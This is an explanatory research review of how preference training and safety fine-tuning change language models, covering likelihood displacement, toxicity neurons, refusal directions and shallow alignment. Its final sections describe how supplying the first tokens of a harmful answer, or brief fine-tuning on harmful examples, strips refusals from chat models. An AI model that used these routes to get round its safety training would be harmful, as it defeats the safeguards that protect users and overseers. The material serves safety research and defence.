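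To test the score, they ranked preference pairs by it and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Groups with higher scores always produced larger falls in the log-probability of the preferred responses, and the lowest-scoring groups produced rises. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted these changes.

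Response length may explain part of the score's success. Hidden states have a large shared component, and in Llama-3-8B more than 99% of the inner products between them were positive. If every hidden state were the same vector μ, the score would be n⁺(n⁻ − n⁺)‖μ‖², where n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues therefore normalised the score by length in their safety experiment.

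That experiment was meant to make two chat models refuse more often. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and refusals counted as preferred. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

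The remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus an SFT loss on the preferred response | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT loss |

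Filtering raised the refusal rate even though the preferred refusals still became much less likely, presumably because the models moved probability to other refusals. Safety therefore depends on where the probability goes. The low-scoring pairs usually contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. When both responses are refusals, the difference between them contains little information about refusing, so training on it can move probability to almost any kind of response.

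Filtering also shortened the training. The training set had about 370 prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs, which fit in one batch of 32. One pass through them is therefore a single step, compared with about 12 for the full set. Refusals fell again when more than 15% of the pairs were kept, which could be due to worse pairs or to more steps. Training on a random 5% would help separate these explanations.

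### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the falling probabilities differently. They look at the push on the rejected response alone, which acts like a negative advantage in reinforcement learning. With step size η, lowering the probability of token b changes the logits by

Δℓ_b = −η(1 − p_b)  and  Δℓᵢ = ηpᵢ for every other token i

The most likely token gets the largest rise, and the push on b is close to its maximum when b is already unlikely. The table shows one step with η = 1 against a token with 1% probability.

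| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.70 | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | +0.20 | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | +0.09 | 5.6% |
| D (penalised) | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

Token D had a probability of only 1%, but penalising it raises A's probability by more than 10 percentage points, mostly taken from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the most likely token other than the penalised one always gains probability, and find that the effect is stronger when the penalised token is less likely. In DPO, the rejected responses often come from another model or a person, so many of their tokens are unlikely under the model being trained.

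They then used DPO to train Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, and tracked the probability of many responses, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones. Almost all became less likely. The exception was the sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

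Their remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 did so in 60%. Before DPO, both judges slightly favoured the baseline.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot explain displacement in the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse, with one-token responses and a fixed hidden state. In the DPO gradient for that setting, the upward push on the preferred token and the downward push on the rejected token cancel at every other logit, so the preferred token never loses probability. But this holds only where the responses share a hidden state. At later positions of the rejected response, the downward push has no matching upward push at the same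 hidden state, so squeezing can still occur. The two mechanisms may well operate together in ordinary DPO.

### A shift that all hidden states share

Neither squeezing nor the difference between two rows explains the failure that Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found in longer or more aggressive preference training. They compared the final hidden states of a model before and after training, and averaged the change over many positions and responses. This average change, b, was nearly the same for preferred and rejected responses. It therefore lowered both of their scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so the loss did little to limit it. (RankMe ignores such a shift too.)

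The shift b changes the logit of token i by uᵢ · b, where uᵢ is the token's unembedding vector. Once the shift lifts some token above the one that normally has the highest logit, the model repeats that token endlessly. In Llama-2-7B, trained on ranked lists of driving decisions, the repeated token was "textt", a fragment that the base model almost never predicts. By the time it collapsed, the model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. Of 17 base models, 14 collapsed in a similar way.

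Several experiments suggest that the shift, b, causes the collapse. Adding b to the hidden states of the untrained base model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of b's effect on the logits from the collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0%. When Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained all the weights, the new unembedding rows alone almost never made the token the top-ranked one. But the old rows mattered a great deal. In most driving runs that ended on a single token, that token's row was among the longest 1%, and a shift along a row's direction raises the token's logit more when the row is long.

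The repeated tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats below the base model's preferred ones, so this collapse is not squeezing, which favours tokens that are already likely. The collapse also depends heavily on the loss. The table compares Llama-2-7B runs on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The target margin is roughly how large the gap per token gets before the loss stops widening it. The lift ratio is the rising token's logit gain divided by its original deficit, so collapse requires a value above 1. The last column shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answers above the base model's.

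| Loss | Target margin (nats) | Lift ratio | Degenerate outputs | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by average log-probability | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| The same, three times as long | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, three times as long | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response and has no reference model. DPO sums the log-probabilities, so a small gain on each of hundreds of tokens is enough to reach its target margin. Adding a reference model to the ranking loss did not prevent collapse, which suggests that DPO avoids collapse because its target margin is low. These runs also started from base models, whereas developers normally do SFT first. From an SFT checkpoint, SimPO did not cause collapse even after three times the usual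 training, although the model's answers got worse.

### Replications and remedies

Later work confirms that displacement is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found lower average log-probabilities for both preferred and rejected responses on held-out data. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text. In that study, however, the preferred responses' DPO reward rose and then fell to about +2. If that reward is the usual scaled log ratio, those responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so the fall is not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

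Researchers disagree about what to do with similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping them but training on them differently. On Llama-3-8B, its method outperformed both DPO with an added SFT loss and DPO-Positive, which penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability. Other remedies change the loss for every pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's measure of distance from the reference model, which reduced displacement in its experiments. It gives a condition that such a measure must meet, but does not prove that meeting it is enough.

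Protecting the preferred response's probability does not necessarily stop the shared shift. In the driving experiments, an added SFT loss and DPO-Positive still left 71 to 81% of the displaced probability on one rare token after the longer training. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues penalised the shift itself, which prevented collapse in the four models they tested with almost no loss of ranking accuracy.

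### Does on-policy reinforcement learning have the same effects?

Lambert suggests that displacement may be one reason methods that sample new answers during training can outperform plain DPO, though the practical impact of displacement is not well known. On-policy training, which samples answers from the current model, should weaken squeezing because the model rarely samples the very unlikely tokens for which the effect is worst. It still produces negative gradients, because wrong answers get a negative advantage.

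Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured what negative gradients do in GRPO. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight answers, applied one update to a fresh copy of the model, and checked how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. It hardly rose for some questions, and it fell for a significant share of those given to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Ignoring the wrong answers made the gains much larger, often by several times. The worst-affected questions had wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, so penalizing them also penalized reasoning steps that the correct answers shared. This is the on-policy counterpart of training on two similar responses.

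Still, the wrong answers were useful, since training Qwen-Math-1.5B only on correct answers gave an average benchmark score 1.3% lower than ordinary GRPO did. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, reducing the penalty only for the tokens in wrong answers that most harmed the correct answers worked better than either method.

Squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that a negative GRPO update also raises the logit of the most likely alternative the most. *SPS* (2026) links this to less varied outputs. But *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training models only on their wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, which suggests that negative updates don't always reduce variety.

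The starting distribution may explain the difference. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when several tokens share most of the probability, penalising one of them moves its probability mainly to the others. Penalising a bad continuation keeps the good ones available if the model has several, but if one continuation already dominates, penalising any other makes it more dominant, whether or not it is correct.

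## Where does safety fine-tuning leave its mark?

Safety fine-tuning could change the vectors of harmful words, change the layers so that hidden states no longer lead to those words, or teach the model to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. The published evidence points mostly to small changes spread over the MLP blocks of many layers. The vectors of harmful words seem to change little; for example, the groups of offensive words in Qwen2.5-1.5B's unembedding matrix survived post-training. But only one study, on a small model from 2019, measured both vocabulary matrices before and after training against harmful output.

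### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

In that study, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. An MLP block consists of neurons, each with two vectors. The key vector kₙ determines how strongly neuron n responds to the hidden state x, and the value vector vₙ is what the neuron adds to it:

MLP(x) = Σₙ mₙvₙ,  where mₙ = g(kₙ · x)

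Here g is a fixed nonlinear function. If we ignore normalisation, the neuron adds mₙ(uᵢ · vₙ) to the logit of token i. Multiplying vₙ by the unembedding matrix therefore shows which tokens the neuron promotes.

To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's final hidden states, with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the classifier's weight vector. The top vectors mostly promote insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the last hidden state lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 provocative prompts.

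For DPO, the preferred text was GPT-2's own continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was a continuation steered towards toxicity. The two texts in a pair differed clearly, unlike the pairs of refusals that caused likelihood displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Training on about 6,000 pairs lowered toxicity to 0.208 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3.

Safety fine-tuning hardly changed the parameters that Lee and colleagues compared. Each one, including the token embeddings and the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The average difference in norm was below 0.00001, except in the unembedding matrix, where it was below 0.001.

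The exception is puzzling because GPT-2 normally uses one table for both embedding and unembedding. It may come from how the analysis software stores or rescales the output copy, so it is weak evidence that DPO changed the output side more. A cosine of 0.99 would allow a change of 14% of a vector's length, but the training settings give a tighter limit, since about 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ can move a typical entry by roughly 0.0015 at most. Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights stayed close because DPO penalises departures from the reference model, but such a short run would have kept them close anyway.

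### How small offsets add up

After DPO, the toxic neurons activated less on the same prompts, although their key and value vectors were almost unchanged. The hidden states reaching them had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the region that activates them.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to the value vectors in earlier layers, and found that most of them had moved in the opposite direction. These changes still produce the shift because GPT-2's nonlinear function gives idle neurons a slightly negative activation, and multiplying a value vector's change by a negative number reverses its direction.

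Suppose 50,000 idle neurons each have an activation of −0.1 and a value vector that has moved by 0.0001 against the shift. Together they move the hidden state by 50,000 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.5. If a toxic neuron's key vector has length 1 and points against the shift, its input might fall from 0.3 to −0.2. Its activation would then fall from 0.19 to −0.08, so the neuron would slightly suppress the words it used to promote.

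### Most of the effect is in other neurons

This account shows how DPO can lower the activations of toxic neurons, but not how much of the fall in toxicity comes from them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They took each model before DPO and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages. The table gives the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

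| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | All toxicity-reducing neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium account for 24% of DPO's effect, a large share for about 0.3% of the model's neurons. In Gemma, the toxic neurons account for only 2.5%. But most of the effect comes from small changes in activation across the whole network. The value vectors again kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their versions before DPO.

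In the last column, Yang and colleagues changed every neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, which was 52 to 58% of all neurons. They sort these neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative. These are the only four combinations possible, and in Llama each group holds about a quarter of the neurons, as expected by chance. The experiment leaves out the neurons that became more toxic, which helps explain why it reduces toxicity more than DPO does in two of the models. It confirms that the effect is widespread, but showing that the four groups are specific to DPO would require a comparison with a random update of the same size.

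Yang and colleagues also found that the pretrained token vectors already contain a usable toxicity direction. They subtracted the average vector of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks", from the average vector of five offensive ones. Using this direction to adjust the activations of just over half the neurons by 1% lowered toxicity scores to between 0.24 and 0.32 without training. A direction from a trained classifier lowered them further, to between 0.13 and 0.24. Training can therefore reduce toxic output by using distinctions already present in the word vectors, without changing those vectors.

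### Separating safe from unsafe inputs

Avoiding offensive words is simpler than refusing harmful requests, because a request can be harmful even if none of its words is harmful by itself. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) designed an artificial language with this property. Each input combines tasks with a text to perform them on, much as "design" and "give the history of" can both apply to a bomb. Of the ten tasks, two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and six are safe or unsafe depending on the text, so changing a single token's vector would not be enough to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones.

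They trained a model with about three million parameters to perform the tasks, then taught it to answer unsafe inputs with a special null token. They used SFT, DPO and unlearning, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers. To see whether the model separated the inputs, they compared an activation a with the average activations for unsafe and safe inputs, μ_U and μ_S:

τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖

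Each activation gets a score that is positive when it is closer to the average for safe inputs than to the average for unsafe inputs. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the later layers. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than SFT did.

The unsafe cluster also became much more anisotropic. One direction accounted for about 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. This is partly because the experiment required the model to give the same answer to every unsafe input, whereas a real assistant's refusals vary more.

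Jain and colleagues then examined the weight update ΔW in the first matrix of the late MLP blocks. In terms of its singular values and vectors, its effect on an input x is

ΔW x = σ₁(b₁ · x)a₁ + σ₂(b₂ · x)a₂ + …

The vectors b₁, b₂ and so on determine which inputs the update acts on. Their dot products with x were much larger for unsafe inputs than for safe ones. If σ₁ is 2 and b₁ · x is 0.8 for an unsafe input but 0.02 for a safe one, the first term has length 1.6 for the unsafe input and 0.04 for the safe one. A small update can therefore change refusals while barely affecting ordinary answers.

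Most of the output directions a₁, a₂ and so on were ones that the original matrix did not use. As with the null-space shares in *GRRR*, the shape of the matrix explains much of this, since a matrix that turns 192 numbers into 768 can use at most 192 of the 768 output dimensions. The better evidence is that safety training used the new directions more than ordinary instruction tuning did.

Jain and colleagues saw similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but they had to compare base models with chat models, so instruction tuning may have caused some of the separation. Like Lee and colleagues, they found that safety fine-tuning can fail because the abilities it suppresses remain in the network.

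### Which weights transfer refusal?

A more direct test is to move weights from a safety-trained model into the model it started from. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* with RealSafe-R1-7B, a DeepSeek reasoning model further trained on about 15,000 safety examples. They tested the hybrids on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered, and on 100 harmless prompts chosen in a similar way to reveal unnecessary refusals.

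| Weights from the safety-trained model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

Zong and colleagues replaced only attention and MLP matrices, so the hybrids seem to have kept the original model's vocabulary matrices. If so, most of these refusals don't depend on any change to the token vectors. The missing 39 refusals could depend on attention, the vocabulary matrices or several parts working together. A hybrid with every layer from the safety-trained model and only the vocabulary matrices from the original would help separate these explanations, but they don't list one.

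The MLP matrices in this model have about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, so the gap between 61 and 8 does not show that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight.

Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated around layers 8 to 11 of 28. Moving the MLP matrices of those four layers produced 13 refusals, more than any other block of four. But the next best block produced 11, and the difference could easily be chance. Moving the second half of the network also produced more refusals than moving the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11. Adding blocks one at a time raised the count from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, before the last block lowered it to 61. The change therefore looks more widespread than local.

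*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measured how much the weights of reasoning models changed when the models were trained to judge a request's safety before reasoning. The largest relative changes were in the gate and up matrices of the MLP blocks, especially in the later layers. The training used LoRA and an additional safety objective, so full fine-tuning might distribute the changes differently.

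### The missing measurement

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the vocabulary matrices before and after safety training alone. Comparisons between base and instruct models can't isolate its effect, because instruct models have also learned a chat format and many other skills. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies "safety tokens", the tokens whose probabilities on harmful questions differ most between a base model and a safety-aligned one. But a token's probability can change because the hidden state moved, so this does not show whether the token's unembedding vector changed.

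When developers use SFT to teach refusals, harmful words appear mainly in the prompts, so their unembedding rows should get much weaker gradients than those of refusal words such as "sorry". DPO pushes the harmful words' rows away more directly when the rejected answers are harmful. One could test this by subtracting the vocabulary matrices of RealSafe-R1-7B from those of its starting model, then comparing the rows for harmful words with those for equally common harmless words.

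### Directions for truth, refusal and confidence

Another way to locate the effect of safety training is to check whether an internal direction from the base model still works after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes such a direction for truthfulness by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, and one for refusal by subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

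The base model's truthfulness direction worked well in the instruct model. For Llama 3.1 8B, each model's direction was used to classify statements from six datasets as true or false, based on the instruct model's hidden states. The base model's direction was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the instruct model's own. It was also about as effective at changing the instruct model's answers from true to false or the reverse.

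The refusal direction changed much more, and the base model's version had very low cosine similarity to the later versions. The table shows how often models refused harmless requests after Du and colleagues added each direction to the models' hidden states.

| Source of the direction | Base model | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT model | not tested | 100% | 98% |
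| Instruct model | not tested | not tested | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction transfers poorly. This is clear for the instruct model, but the base direction still caused refusals 85% of the time in the SFT model. We can't attribute this difference to preference training, because different developers trained the two models. The SFT model is an early stage of Tülu 3, and the instruct model is Meta's. Even so, the SFT model's direction worked almost perfectly in Meta's model. Two separate post-training efforts, starting from the same base model, seem to have produced compatible refusal directions.

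The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may represent harmful subject matter more than the decision to refuse. The direction vectors may also differ in length, and adding a shorter vector has a weaker effect. Rescaling them to the same length would show how much this difference matters.

After further fine-tuning, a model can also still recognise harm but stop refusing. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a model that "no longer acts on what it recognizes". A classifier trained on its hidden states could not predict at any layer whether the model would refuse. But if a model almost never refuses, there is hardly any variation to predict, so the classifier would fail even if some trace of the decision remained.

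For confidence, Du and colleagues studied entropy neurons, which are MLP neurons in the last layer that make a model more or less certain without changing its ranking of tokens. Such a neuron has a long value vector v with nearly the same cosine to every unembedding row, so the variance

Var[ (uᵢ · v) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖v‖) ]

over all tokens i is very small. Adding v to the hidden state changes all logits by similar amounts, which the softmax largely cancels. But it also makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else and the probabilities become more even.

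The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar vector lengths and variances. This suggests that post-training preserved the geometric relation between these neurons and the unembedding matrix. Du and colleagues infer that the neurons cannot explain why confidence differs between base and post-trained models. However, they compared weights, and the same neurons could still respond more or less strongly after post-training.

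### New features or old ones?

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as Python code.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of variance the features left unexplained by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3%. The base model's features therefore still describe the chat model fairly well.

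But the chat model uses those features differently. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were in both sets. A combination of the chat model's 64 features made it refuse harmless requests about half the time, while the base model's 64 did so less than 5% of the time. Galichin and colleagues conclude that safety training reuses existing features by making them respond to new inputs.

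Some of the difference may come from the prompts rather than safety training, because the chat model's activations were taken at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break. The direction reconstructed from the 64 chat features had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, which covers about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could involve other old features or something new.

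Crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for two models, often seem to find features that exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that most of these can be artefacts of the standard training method, because the base model may have the same feature or represent it with other features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used an improved method and found a feature for refusing copyright requests in GPT-OSS-20B, but the comparison was between models with different architectures, so the result does not show what post-training added.

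In a two-week project described on the forum LessWrong, Jacob and Santiago trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the base and chat activations of Gemma 2 2B. They examined one token in a refusal, where the base model predicted a quotation mark with 99% probability and the chat model wrote "you". Adding a single feature to the base model's hidden state made it predict "you" with 90% probability and halved the gap between the two models' predictions. But when the base model continued from "you", it still carried out the request 71% of the time, compared with 92% after the quotation mark. Jacob and Santiago call their results preliminary.

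*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find where a 26-layer model separates safe from unsafe examples. The features hardly separated them in layers 0 to 6 but separated them almost completely in layers 15 to 23. The evidence is plots of the main directions, which can miss weaker differences. Early hidden states are closest to the embedding rows, so the result still suggests that the model detects harmful content mainly by combining words in its layers.

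## Do small geometric changes mean that alignment is shallow?

Many of the measured changes are small. Mistral 7B's token vectors turned by about 10 degrees in post-training, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B changed by about 3%, and DPO made GPT-2 less toxic through tiny changes to many neurons. Whether these results support the superficial alignment hypothesis depends on what "shallow" means. The word can mean at least five things, and alignment can be shallow in some of these senses but not others.

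| Sense of depth | Alignment is shallow if |
|---|---|
| Distance in weights | The post-trained weights are close to the base model's |
| Position in the network | The changes are confined to a few layers, for example near the output |
| Position in the response | Training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer |
| Breadth of behaviour | The model behaves well only in situations like those in training |
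| Resistance to later training | A little more training removes the behaviour |

The best-known evidence for shallowness comes from what models write, not from their weights.

### How often base and chat models choose the same token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and chat models one token at a time. They had the chat model answer a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

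Across 1,000 questions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B chose the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and one of its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The chosen tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or parts of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models usually agreed on tokens that conveyed facts, and they differed less as an answer went on.

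Lin and colleagues then made base models act as assistants without further training by putting a system prompt and three carefully written example answers before each question. On their own test of 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. These models are from 2023, and newer assistants also learn long reasoning and tool use, which three examples might not bring out.

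These results suggest that the base models already had most of the knowledge that the chat models used. But the prompt changed the answers a great deal without changing the weights, so a small change in weights need not mean a small change in behaviour.

The 77.7% figure also overstates how similar the models are. The base model always continued text that the chat model had written, so by the middle of an answer it was completing a polite, well-organised reply that it might never have started on its own. Small differences also add up. If the models agreed independently at each position with a probability of 77.7%, they would write the same first 20 tokens only 0.6% of the time. A single token can reverse an answer, as when "cannot" replaces "can", even if the other 99 tokens out of 100 match.

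### Three hand-written rules

Even if few tokens change, it could be hard to know which ones to change. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but choosing the right moves for the other 5% could still be very complicated.

To find out how complicated it is for language models, they wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the base version of Llama 2 7B. If the rules give token w a total score of r(w) after text x, its new probability is

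p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the same as adding r(w) to the token's logit. One rule raises the score of the token that ends the response as the response gets longer. Another adds a fixed score, positive or negative, to each of 15 words at every position. The last lowers the score of any token that the response has already used.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the result with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, trained on about a thousand examples. They used another language model to judge which answer was better, so equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

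| Model | Wins against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| With all three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the rule for ending | 10.4% |
| Without the rule for repetition | 14.3% |
| Without the rule for 15 words | 16.3% |

The rules have only about 17 adjustable numbers, but they bring the base model almost halfway to equal quality. Hewitt and colleagues tested them on only one model, whose pretraining data may have included instructions. Most of the rule-based answers they print are coherent but not very good.

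Training on data that seems unsuited to the purpose also worked. A model trained only on responses, without the instructions, won 43.3% of the time. A model trained only on school mathematics problems won 23.7% of the time, and one trained on poems won 22.9%, although training on chess games did not help. These methods may have worked because the base model could already match responses to instructions. In a further test, it gave the correct response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. However, the base model gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either response.

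This is strong evidence that basic instruction following needs little new knowledge, but it isn't evidence that safety training is equally simple. The rule for 15 words lowers the scores of "I", "We" and "Should" because the base model often used them to refuse harmless requests, whereas safety training has to make some refusals more likely.

### The same rule as a change to the unembedding matrix

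The rule for 15 words also shows how little the unembedding matrix would need to change. Adding a vector Δuᵢ to a token's row changes its logit by

Δℓᵢ = Δuᵢ · h

Final hidden states share a large common component, so adding a vector along that component to a token's unembedding row changes the token's logit by a similar amount at every position. Suppose every final hidden state h has a dot product of 32 with some unit vector m. Adding 0.125m to a token's row then raises its logit by 4, which multiplies the ratio of its probability to that of any unchanged token by about 55.

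If the matrix has 32,000 rows of length 1.28, each of the 15 rows changes by about 10% of its length. The whole matrix changes by only 0.2%, and the average cosine between old and new rows stays above 0.99999. Averages over the vocabulary would therefore show almost nothing, even though the change affects the model's choice at every position. The rules for ending and repetition are harder to reproduce this way because they depend on the text so far, and the layers would have to supply that information through h.

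Training a small number of parameters can also have a large effect. Jha and colleagues improved a model's performance in mathematics by learning only a multiplier for each channel. But training few parameters can still change the weights a lot, because a single multiplier has the same effect as rescaling every weight that takes input from its channel.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

Safety training seems to depend especially on how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested base and chat models on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made the base models begin with a refusal too, most of the harmful answers disappeared.

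| Base model | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 1.0% |

A base model has seen many refusals in its pretraining text, where people who begin with an apology rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by making the model more likely to open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal.

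To check whether it does so, Qi, Panda and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position with the KL divergence,

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chat model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the base model's. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If these are 0.5 and 0.8 for a harmful answer in the base model, the model gives that answer with a probability of 0.4. Lowering only the first value to 0.001 cuts this to 0.0008, a 500-fold reduction. But if the first token appears anyway, the probability that the model completes the harmful answer is still 0.8. In the experiments, the chat version of Llama 2 gave a harmful answer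 about half the time when the first ten tokens of one were supplied.

This weakness depends on how developers train the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the chat model further on 256 examples in which a response starts to comply with a harmful request and then switches to a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. In the same test with ten tokens, harmful answers fell from 51.5% to 2.9%, while the model's score on general instructions fell only slightly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement from a form of DPO that trains in stages. This method averaged 9.0 on the paper's measure of how strongly a model suppresses the tokens of an unsafe response at positions 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

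Changes that appear mainly at the start of a response can still involve much of the network. In the reasoning model that Zong and colleagues studied, transferring refusal behaviour to another model worked best with MLP matrices from many layers. A model has to detect that a request is harmful before it can produce the first word of a refusal, and that may take most of its layers.

A model may also continue to recognise harm after its output stops showing that it does. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the hidden states there. These states separated harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the responses got longer. The hidden states at ordinary response tokens gave a much weaker signal, so a study that looked only at those would have underestimated what the model could detect. The model does not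 necessarily use this information to stop a harmful response.

### How easily further training removes refusals

Refusals that depend on the first few tokens may also be easy to lose. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The model's predictions changed most at the start of its answers.

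They then repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens. The model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the view that much of this model's safety behaviour depends on the first few tokens.

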